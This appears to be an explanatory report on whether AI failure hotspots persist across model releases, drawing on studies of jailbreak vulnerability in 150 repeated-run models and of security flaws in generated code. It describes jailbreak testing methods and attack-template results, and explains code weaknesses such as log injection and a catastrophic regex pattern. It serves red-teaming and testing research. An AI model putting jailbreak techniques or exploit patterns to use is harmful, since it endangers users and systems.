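# Whether AI failure hotspots persist across model releases, and how to target tests

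## What a failure hotspot is and how to tell whether it persists

AI systems fail more often on some tasks than on others. A chatbot may refuse nearly every request for help with a weapon but reproduce copyrighted lyrics half the time, and a coding assistant may write sound database queries but flawed login pages. Testers find these weak spots by running many trials and recording which ones fail. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers replace the models often, sometimes within months, and each time the testers are left with results about a system that people will soon stop using.

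Suppose a team tested the old version of a model on 100 kinds of task and listed the ten where it failed most. The team can afford only a fraction of those trials for the new version. If the new version fails on the same tasks, the list shows where to test first, but if the failures have moved to other tasks, the team will spend money on tests it no longer needs. The team also cannot assume that the newer version is safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an AI system acts on its own and can break a rule to reach a target. The rate of violations fell in five of the nine successors and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, more in both cases than sampling error would explain. These overall rates do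 not show whether the older and newer models failed in the same scenarios.

An area is any unit in which testers count failures, such as a single prompt, a task scenario, a category of flaw or a cluster of similar inputs. A hotspot is an area whose true failure rate is well above the system's average. The true rate is the share of trials that would fail if testers could run an unlimited number. In practice they estimate it with a measured rate from perhaps five or twenty trials, and the gap between the two rates causes most of the difficulty in studying hotspots. A release is a version of a model or system that a developer puts into use. Persistence is the degree to which the areas that fail most in one release also fail most in the next. Retention is the share of the old release's hotspots that are still hotspots in the new one.

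Whether hotspots persist is separate from how often a system fails overall. If a new release halves the failure rate in every area, the hotspots stay the same, but they may all disappear in a release that leaves the overall rate unchanged.

Whether a hotspot persists also depends on how finely the testers divide the inputs. Suppose a category contains 20 prompts that ask for copyrighted text. The old release fails on prompts 1 to 6, and the new one fails on prompts 11 to 16. The hotspot has persisted at the category level, with a 30% failure rate in both releases, but retention at the level of single prompts is zero. The team has good reason to write more prompts about copyright, but rerunning the six old failures on the new release would find no failures.

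### What a release can change

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model from a large text corpus, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers then add software around the model, such as filters, standing instructions, tools, and rules that send some requests to a different model. A new release can change any of these, and some changes may move the hotspots further than others.

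The smallest change to the model itself is to keep the same base model and change only the post-training. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and a release based on its predecessor in this way can retain much of what the predecessor learned in pretraining.

A developer can also repeat pretraining on the same data. The new base model will differ from the old one because random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, differ between the runs. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Companies have little reason to pay for a second run and change nothing else, so outsiders rarely see this case in a product, but researchers can create it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from several pretraining runs on each of a range of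 datasets and gave them all the same safety training. This let them separate the effect of a new run from the effect of new data. A commercial release usually combines the two, so a tester who finds that the hotspots have moved cannot tell which change was responsible.

New data or a new architecture makes a larger break. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Version numbers are a poor guide to such breaks. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 looks minor, but The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that it brought a new base model.

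Finally, a developer can change the safeguards or software around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. The earlier Claude Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A tester who sent such requests to Fable 5 would have been measuring the failures of Opus 4.8. If the developer then changed the routing rule, hotspots could appear or vanish in those three subjects without changing in others.

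Changes of this last kind can also happen unannounced, which makes it harder to compare an old version with a new one. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which dated version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept offering "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while the model behind that name went through several versions. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system on offer was the one described in the safety documents. A tester should therefore request a dated version wherever one exists, but should also recognize that a matching identifier is weaker evidence than it seems that the model is unchanged.

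### Three measures and what chance alone would give

The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, r, between each area's failure rate in the old release and its rate in the new one. It equals 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the two sets of rates are unrelated. With 100 areas, r would fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of comparisons between unrelated releases.

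Zero is a lenient baseline for this correlation, however, because some inputs are hard for almost any model and others are easy for almost any model, so even two systems with no common history will usually show a positive correlation. Chang and colleagues note this for jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's training to refuse. Models in general refuse the plainest requests and comply with the best-disguised ones. The researchers therefore also compared models that shared neither a pretraining run nor a dataset. A tester who wants to know whether hotspots carry over from one release to the next could similarly compute the old release's correlation with a competitor's model, since only the amount by which the correlation between releases exceeds that figure reflects their shared history.

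Correlation uses every area, including the dozens where little goes wrong. A tester with a short list cares more about the top of the ranking, which retention measures directly. If six of the ten worst areas in the old release are also among the ten worst in the new one, retention is 60%. If the new list were a random draw of ten areas from 100, it would share one area with the old list on average (10 × 10 / 100), so chance retention is 10%. The two lists would share three or more areas by chance about 6% of the time.

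That chance level depends on the length of the new list, which can vary when testers define hotspots by a threshold. Suppose the old release has ten hotspots and the new one has 30, including nine of the original ten. Retention is 90%, but a random list of 30 would have caught three of the ten on average, and 21 of the new release's hotspots were not on the old list.

Jaccard overlap, the third measure, accounts for those 21 areas. It is the number of areas on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, which here is 9 / 31, or 0.29. For two lists of ten that share six areas it is 6 / 14, or 0.43, and for two random lists of ten out of 100 it is about 0.05. Retention suits a tester who wants to know whether the old list is still worth following. Jaccard overlap also reflects how much the old list leaves out, so a team that reports only retention can miss many new failures.

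### Why noise misleads in both directions

A system without any hotspots can still appear to have them. Suppose it has 100 areas, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and testers run 20 trials in each. Each area has a 1.6% chance of producing four or more failures, so on average about 1.6 of the 100 areas will show a measured rate of 20% or more, at least four times the true rate. When the team tests those areas again, on the same release or the next, their measured rates will fall back to about 5%.

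Areas that testers pick for their extreme measured failure rates tend to have less extreme rates when measured again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If a developer patches the worst areas and retests only those, failures may drop even if the patches fixed nothing.

Noise can also hide real persistence. Suppose ten of the 100 areas are now real hotspots with a true failure rate of 30%, while the other 90 stay at 5%. The testers list every area with a measured rate of 20% or more, then repeat the whole exercise on the unchanged system. The table gives the average results, calculated from the binomial distribution.

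| Trials per area | Real hotspots on the list (out of 10) | False hotspots on the list | Share of the list that reappears in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 40% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 77% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 99% |

With five trials per area, a single failure puts an area on the list, and most of the listed areas are not real hotspots. Retention is 40%, compared with the 29% expected by chance, since the second list holds about 29 of the 100 areas. A tester who saw these figures for two successive releases would probably conclude that most of the hotspots had moved, even though all of them stayed in the same areas.

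Actual models vary in much the same way when nobody has changed them. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models, small by commercial standards at 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). Another model labelled each answer a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. Part of that variation comes from mixing temperatures. Across five answers at a single temperature, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, where the randomness is nominally off, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0.

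The judge causes some of these changes. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. The flip counts also overstate the instability for most purposes, since one stray label in 20 is enough to count as a flip. A stricter check on Llama 3.1 8B compared the label of a single answer with the majority label over five. The two agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. But a tester who ran each request once on two releases at temperature 1.0 would still see roughly one label in ten, or more, change for reasons unrelated to the release.

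Instability was greatest in the kind of area that ends up on a hotspot list. Requests for copyrighted text had the highest compliance rate, and 89% of the 112 requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. We should expect something like this, because with 20 trials the standard error of a measured rate is about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 5% and about 10 points when it is 30%, so testers measure hotspots least precisely.

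Running each prompt more times improves the estimate of its failure rate, up to a point. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models the same set of about 90 prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with 100. For every model, fewer prompts appeared free of failures in the longer test. This is expected, because a prompt with a true failure rate of 20% produces no failures in three trials about half the time. The estimated rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and further answers added little precision.

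Old and new releases need the same definition of failure and the same judge, even if that means relabelling the old answers, because running more trials can't correct for a change in either. Counting only harmful output as failure, Broadwater found that Gemma 3N E4B failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Counting any failure to refuse as well raised the ratio to eleven, and adding gibberish lowered it to two and a half. The choice of judge also matters. On the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of Larsen's judges changed its label for 32% of requests and the other for 27%.

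### Correcting for noise

A tester can allow for this noise by measuring reliability, the correlation that a set of measured rates would have with a second set from an identical test. Reliability equals the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the measured rates. In a suite where the true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 0.71 with 20 trials per area, 0.38 with five and 0.11 with one. Even if two releases had identical true rates, the correlation between their measured rates would average no higher than these values.

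Charles Spearman published the remedy in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of old × reliability of new)

If the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.72 / √(0.8 × 0.9), or 0.85. The tester has to estimate the reliabilities but can do so without extra trials. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model to each prompt, computed each prompt's failure rate separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, and correlated the two sets of rates. That correlation, r, gives the reliability of a rate based on ten answers. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts it to the reliability of a rate based on all 20, so a correlation of 0.67 becomes a reliability of 0.80.

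The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the observed correlation becomes an error of 0.33 in the corrected one, which can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If a judge mislabels the same prompts in the same way for both releases, it creates agreement that doesn't come from the models, and the correction enlarges that agreement. Chang and colleagues labelled a sample of answers by hand to guard against this.

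Correcting the correlation does not fix the list of hotspots, which still contains false entries and overstates the old release's failure rates. Choosing the hotspots on one half of the trials and measuring their failure rates on the other half removes this inflation. Suppose the ten worst areas by the odd-numbered trials failed 34% of the time in those trials and 25% of the time in the even-numbered ones. The 25% is the fair estimate because it is unaffected by the luck that put an area on the list. If the new release fails 24% of the time in those areas, comparing that with 34% would suggest a large improvement, but comparing it with 25% shows almost no change. Splitting the trials makes the list somewhat less accurate, because it is based on ten trials instead of 20. The new release's trials don't need to be split, because they did not influence the choice of hotspots.

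For retention and Jaccard overlap, the simplest safeguard is to test the old release again, if the developer still offers it, and compare the two hotspot lists. In the example with 20 trials per area, an unchanged system kept 77% of its list, so a new release that keeps 70% has kept nearly as much as an unchanged system would.

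## Jailbreak vulnerabilities in 150 models trained from repeated runs

Developers usually change several things at once between releases, so the clearest evidence about why hotspots move comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. The researchers repeat a training run with a new random seed and see what changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported that models with equal scores on ordinary test data can behave differently on stress tests, which probe one behaviour such as fairness or robustness, because of choices as arbitrary as the seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining of BERT, an early Google language model. A measure of gender bias averaged 0.45 across the runs, and two runs that differed only in their seed were 0.20 apart. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs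 of small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outlier runs, training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed. None of these projects trained its models to refuse harmful requests, so they could not show whether repeating a run moves jailbreak hotspots.

### How the experiment worked

Chang and colleagues studied that question in October 2026. They used the 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a text corpus plus choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix its sources. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three pretraining runs of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) that differ only in their seed. The researchers post-trained each of these 75 base models twice on the same data, changing only the order of the examples, which gave them 150 models.

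Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which produced about 9.6 million answers across the 150 models. Each prompt counts as one area. The WildJailbreak dataset supplied 2,000 of the prompts, and the other 1,212 came from HarmBench, a benchmark whose jailbreak prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 reusable attack templates. A classifier model called WildGuard labeled answers as refusals or non-refusals. A prompt's failure rate was the share of coherent answers that were labeled non-refusals.

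The researchers then compared the models, which all had the same architecture and post-training data, in pairs. Pairs they call twins share a base model and differ only in the order of their post-training examples, so they resemble two releases built on one base model. Same-recipe pairs come from separate pretraining runs on the same data and resemble two releases whose developer repeated pretraining and changed nothing else. Cross-recipe pairs come from separate pretraining runs on different data and resemble two releases whose developer repeated pretraining with new data.

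### What a new pretraining run changes

After correction for sampling noise, two identical models would correlate at 1. Twins averaged 0.984, so a different order of post-training examples barely changed which prompts jailbroke a model. Same-recipe pairs averaged 0.811 and cross-recipe pairs 0.779. Repeating pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. This ranking held in all 25 recipes, and the least similar twins (0.966) were more alike than the most similar same-recipe pair (0.857). Chang and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

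More unusual data had a larger effect. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text scored highest, and its models correlated with those of other recipes at 0.647. The small average effect of data therefore applies to recipes that resemble one another, as most of these did. The correlation was also lower, at 0.636 on average, between the 150 models and OLMo 2 1B, a released model from the institute behind DataDecide that had a different pretraining run but similar post-training.

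Much of the 0.811 correlation between same-recipe pairs reflects prompts that are hard or easy for any model. Because the HarmBench prompts reuse the same templates and requests, the researchers could remove this shared part by estimating how strong each template was and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracting both. The remainder shows whether a particular template worked unusually well with a particular request. On this remainder, twins still correlated at 0.946, while same-recipe pairs fell to 0.421 and cross-recipe pairs to 0.365.

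The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of post-training examples. These shares are uncertain, and with a second judge, the data accounted for 23% and the run for 49%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that changing only the fine-tuning seed can also shift a model's overall score, with five copies of one model sometimes receiving substantially different harmfulness scores.

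Because of this variation, a small change in the overall failure rate is weak evidence of whether a new release is safer. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's average failure rate typically differed from the average for its data recipe by about 3.4 percentage points. Two models from separate runs on the same data would therefore typically differ by about 5 points.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

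In a test on one DataDecide run, repeating pretraining from the same seed did little to recreate the original base model's hotspots. The researchers repeated the run twice, using roughly 745 GPU-hours each time. Models built on different versions of that run correlated at 0.844. For the same data recipe, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and twins at 0.985, so reusing the seed recovered only about 18% of the difference. New hardware does not explain the loss, because the two reruns shared hardware and were barely closer to each other (0.851) than to the original (0.839 and 0.842).

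Tiny numerical differences seem to be enough to make runs from the same seed diverge. In a separate check, three runs from one seed already had slightly different weights after the first training step. A likely cause is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. The differences grew over a full run. By the end, the distance between the weights of the original run and its first rerun was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed. In other runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run did not detectably raise the correlation.

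Hotspots should therefore carry over best when a new release reuses the old base model's weights. If a developer instead retrains from scratch with the same recipe, the new model will fail on noticeably different prompts.

Briefly extending pretraining may change how a model responds to the usual safety training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and gave them different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier pretraining. After the first stage of post-training, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. After identical further training, their overall scores were very different. These scores do not show whether failures moved from some prompts to others.

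Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference between runs to how strongly a model's internal activity, before it answers, points in a direction associated with refusing. They measured this as a single number for each prompt in one model, then replaced those numbers with the ones from a model trained in another run. The edited model's failures became more like the other model's, closing about 49% of the gap between a same-recipe correlation and a twin correlation. When they assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. They ran this experiment on only one data recipe, but the result suggests that runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal.

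### Changing the safety data

All the comparisons so far kept the safety training the same, which developers have little reason to do. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues describe a test in which they changed it for the three base models of one recipe. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training, about 13% of that stage's data, with the same number from other public datasets. They expected models with the same pretraining run but different safety data to be more alike than models with the same safety data but separate pretraining runs.

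Jailbreak vulnerabilities in models that shared a run but not their safety data correlated at 0.558, which is 0.256 lower than in same-recipe pairs with the original safety data. Testers therefore cannot assume that hotspots will stay in place just because the base model has not changed.

Almost all of the shortfall came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where changing the safety data reduced the correlation to 0.390, compared with 0.854 for same-recipe pairs. On the HarmBench prompts, the correlation was 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for same-recipe pairs. The drop on WildJailbreak probably occurred because nearly half of the removed examples came from its own training set, so the original post-training had taught the models to handle such prompts. The researchers say the result is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

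If the explanation is right, a developer who trains a model on examples resembling a tester's prompts can move the hotspots among those prompts while leaving other hotspots mostly in place. This is likely in practice, since developers have good reason to train against jailbreaks that testers report. In the experiment, the new safety data also cut the average failure rate on the jailbreak prompts from 49% to 25%. But the experiment covered only one replacement dataset, and another might have moved the hotspots more or less.

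Models with different safety data were still more alike if they shared a pretraining run, correlating at 0.558 compared with 0.470 if they did not. This matters to outside testers, who often don't know whether a release has a new base model. When the safety data stayed the same, failure rates on 50 random prompts matched a model to its own pretraining run, out of 75, in 98% of attempts. When the safety data changed, 50 prompts identified the right run in only 14% of attempts. Using all the prompts identified the run for each of the 12 models tested, but sometimes by a very small margin. A close match between two releases is therefore good evidence that they share a base model, while a poor match could come from a new base model or from new safety training.

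### Why the best attack changes while the old list still works

The attack template that succeeded most often on one model was also the most successful on its twin in 67% of pairs, but this fell to 27% when the second model came from another run on the same data. Yet the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often broke a model from another run 93% as often. The researchers used half of the first model's answers to pick these 322 prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate on them.

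| Measure | Twins (same base model) | Same-recipe pairs | Cross-recipe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template's lead of 10–20 points on one model reverses on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

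Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A small shift can change which of the 91 templates ranks first, because several strong ones may have similar success rates. Suppose the top three succeed 94%, 92% and 90% of the time on the old model. If a new run lowers only the first by five points, it loses first place but still succeeds 89% of the time. The actual shifts were often larger, as the reversal of 10- to 20-point leads shows. Each template's score also came from only 5 to 24 prompts, whereas the score for the worst tenth is an average over 322 prompts, so a large drop on some of them changes the average little.

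WildGuard classified 53% of all answers as failures, and the first model failed on its worst prompts nearly every time, so a list with no predictive value would have scored a little over 50%. The old list scored 93%, but a list from a model trained on different data scored 92%. Most of the old list's value therefore came from prompts that break many models, and a tester without results from the previous release could have used results from another model with similar safety training.

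The middle row of the table is the closest measure of retention. A randomly chosen prompt has about a 22% chance of breaking a model in at least 90% of attempts, so 60.9% is well above chance. It is also closer to the practical maximum than it looks, because even twins reached only 75.0%, partly due to sampling noise.

Most of the prompts that dropped off the list still worked, but less often. In same-recipe pairs, 17% of prompts broke exactly one of the two models at least nine times in ten, but only about 0.2% broke one model that often and the other no more than one time in ten. A weakened hotspot can still matter, since a user can repeat a request. For prompts where a model had fully complied at least once in testing, Larsen estimated that it would take a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer.

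A tester with a small budget who wants to find failures in a new release should give more weight to the 93%, because it means the old list is still a good place to look. The 27% matters more to a tester who wants to identify the most effective attack, rank several attacks, or judge a defence by its performance against the strongest one. That tester has to measure the ranking again on the new model.

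A tester who reran only the old hotspots would find many of a new model's failures but miss a large share of them. The researchers counted carry-over in both directions within each pair, so the 60.9% carry-over rate also means that about 39% of the prompts that reliably broke a model from a new run would have been missing from the old model's list. For twins the figure was 25%, part of it due to chance.

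### How far the results apply

The largest models in the experiment had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Larger models were hard to include because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and an earlier study needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The results show no clear trend with size that could be extrapolated to larger models. Between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the gap between twins and same-recipe pairs narrowed from 0.204 to 0.171 when any answer other than a refusal counted as a failure, but widened from 0.064 to 0.165 when only harmful answers counted.

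WildGuard also missed many refusals. In an audit of 400 answers, human reviewers confirmed only about 53% of the failures it reported, though it detected nearly all the real ones. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate across the 150 models from 53% to 28%. The errors could also inflate the correlation between twins, because twins often give nearly identical answers.

To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation between twins was still higher than between same-recipe pairs, by 0.156, compared with 0.203 when WildGuard labelled the same answers. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The hand-labelled answers cover only 100 prompts, too few to recheck the figures for templates or for the worst tenth. The 93% figure may partly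 reflect prompts on which WildGuard repeatedly mistook refusals for failures.

A commercial release would also change more than this experiment did. Every model came from one family of pretraining runs and one post-training pipeline, with a single test of different safety data, whereas a developer might change the architecture, size, data, safety training and filters together. For a release with a new base model, 0.811 is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The 0.984 for twins is just as optimistic for a release that keeps its base model, unless the developer also keeps the safety data.

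## Security flaws in generated code across three releases of seven model families

The jailbreak experiment changed one thing at a time in small models. Code security offers evidence about commercial models, whose releases can differ in many ways at once. Testers also need no judge model, because they can run a generated program and check whether an attack on it works. Researchers sort the flaws into categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains, and these categories are broader than single jailbreak prompts.

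In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families. Two are from Google and OpenAI, which keep their models' weights private, and the other five are from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, which publish theirs. The researchers tested three successive flagship releases from each family, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, plus smaller, cheaper models from the same family where available. Releases within a family can differ in size, whether the model reasons before it answers, and whether the developer specialized it for code.

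### Two ways to measure insecure code

The tasks come from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 31 categories of weakness. It has 119 tasks: 25 in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 19 in Go and 31 in C, 11 of which deal only with memory errors. Each task gives the model an unfinished function with a comment that describes what it should do but doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the finished function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the flaw. Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure solution to every task, so each task is known to be solvable.

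Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in all. They used two security measures from an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), *Smarter, but Not Safer*. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and withstand the attack. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security test. If 80 of a model's 100 programs work and 60 of those are secure, the gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 and the conditional rate is 20 / 80, or 25%. If 95 of the next release's 100 programs work and 75 of those are secure, the gap is still 0.20, but the conditional rate has fallen to 21%.

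Google's flagship models followed roughly the same pattern. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares hardly changed, going from about 31 to 28 percentage points. But among the programs that worked, the share with security flaws fell from about 44% to 30%. This last rate is the better guide to hotspots, because a model that can't write working programs in some category would look safe there if judged by the gap.

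The gap also depends on how many attempts the model gets. With one attempt, it is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, it is the expected share of tasks for which the model produces at least one working program but no secure one. A task that the model solves securely half the time therefore adds to the one-attempt gap but adds almost nothing to the 50-attempt gap.

Every family's newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than its first. Every family also narrowed the gap significantly on at least one of the two counts, but none closed it. With one attempt, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

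### Which flaws stayed and which moved

Log injection and HTTP response splitting stayed near the maximum rate in almost every model. In log injection, an attacker forges a log entry by putting a line break in text that the program logs. In response splitting, an attacker uses line breaks in an HTTP header to control the rest of a web server's reply. The one exception was OpenAI on response splitting, where GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's newest models lost part of that gain.

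Separate tests by Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, support the finding on log injection. In July 2025, Veracode reported that models failed to prevent it in 88% of cases. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported the same result, an average pass rate of 12%. In August 2026, Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reported that log injection remained a pronounced weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol.

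Other categories improved in some families and not in others. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code in a web page that others open, and path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to expose. XPath injection lets an attacker change the meaning of a query to an XML document. The last row of the table covers programs that fail to check a cryptographic signature properly.

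| Category | Families whose newest flagships had improved strongly | Families that still had a high rate or improved little |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | OpenAI (to zero), Google, DeepSeek, MiniMax | Qwen (still at the maximum), Z.ai, Moonshot (worse than before) |
| Path traversal | OpenAI, DeepSeek | Google, Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax (all at 50% or more) |
| XPath injection | OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai | Google, DeepSeek |
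| Signature checks | Google, OpenAI | All five families with published weights |

DeepSeek fixed most of its cross-site scripting flaws but not its XPath injection flaws, while Z.ai did the reverse. Security flaws declined overall in both families, but a tester could not have predicted from that trend which types would persist in each.

A third group of flaws grew worse in the newest models. Out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory it should not, had a rate of zero in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but returned in OpenAI's newest models. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage, was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models. Uncontrolled resource consumption, in which a crafted input exhausts a computer's resources, worsened in the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's newest models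 also mishandled untrusted stored data in nearly every working program where that flaw could arise.

### Why log injection lasts and resource consumption appears

Santos de Moura and colleagues read insecure programs to find out what had gone wrong. For log injection, models in every family wrote the user's message into the log without first removing line breaks. An attacker could send a message that ends one entry and begins another with a false time and event. For response splitting, the programs checked the type of the header's value but did not remove line breaks from it.

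We have no particular reason to expect a new release to correct this omission. The program works without the missing step, so ordinary functional tests would not reveal the omission, and nothing in the request prompts the model to add the step. Independently trained model families made the same mistake, which suggests a cause common to the whole field. We should therefore expect the hotspot to persist until a developer trains against it. GPT-5's partial success on response splitting shows that a model can fix such a flaw.

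Resource consumption had a different cause. Earlier models solved the task with a plain text search, while the newest flagships treated the user's search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match in text. Some regular expressions make the search try every way of dividing up a string before it fails. The pattern (a+)+$, applied to 30 copies of the letter "a" followed by an exclamation mark, can require hundreds of millions of attempts, because there are 2²⁹ ways to split the 30 letters into groups. Each further letter doubles that number. Since the user supplied both the pattern and the text, an attacker could choose a pair that stalls the program. GitHub's *Regular expression injection* recommends a function that makes special characters in the user's input match literally, which in effect restores the plain search.

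The older models avoided the problem because they used a simpler method, and they may never have had to guard against it. A tester could not have predicted from their low failure rate that the next release would switch methods. More flexible code can also reflect greater ability, so this kind of hotspot may appear because a model has improved. To find it early, testers would have to look for changes in how a new release solves tasks, as well as for tasks where the old one failed.

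Cannavale and colleagues give a similar explanation for out-of-bounds reads. The newer GPT and Claude models attempted more elaborate low-level optimizations in C and C++, while older ones wrote more conservative code. Neither study tested these explanations, for example by asking a new model to use the old method and checking whether the flaw disappeared.

### What an earlier study found in GPT, Claude and Llama

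Cannavale and colleagues had already used the same 119 tasks to test four successive releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. They collected ten programs per task from each of the 12 models and published conditional vulnerability rates for 12 categories. The table gives the GPT rates for every category in which at least one of the four releases had a rate above zero.

| Category | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
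|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HTTP response splitting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Path traversal | 100% | 100% | 81% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Server-side request forgery | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Integer overflow | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Inefficient regular expressions | 0% | 0% | 64% | 75% |
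| Unsafe loading of stored data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |

The figure for GPT-5.2 on path traversal is uncertain, since Cannavale and colleagues give 18% in their text and 0% in their chart.

These rates give a rough estimate of retention, the share of hotspots that remain hotspots in a later release. If a hotspot is a category in which at least half of the working programs are insecure, each GPT release has five. Successive releases kept four, three and four of the previous release's five. Only two of GPT-4 Turbo's five, log injection and response splitting, were still hotspots in GPT-5.2, a retention of 40%. Five categories drawn at random from the 12 in the chart would include about 42% of the old list on average. Among these categories, the old list was therefore useful from one release to the next but no better than chance over the whole series. If none of the 19 categories missing from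 the chart was a hotspot, chance retention would be only 16%.

Claude and Llama changed less. Across the nine steps between consecutive releases in the three families, 37 of 45 hotspots (82%) persisted. Some of this persistence reflects flaws that nearly all models share. A list of Claude 4 Sonnet's hotspots would have included three of GPT-5.2's five, and a list of GPT-4.1's would have included four, so using an earlier release from the same family caught only one more category in this case.

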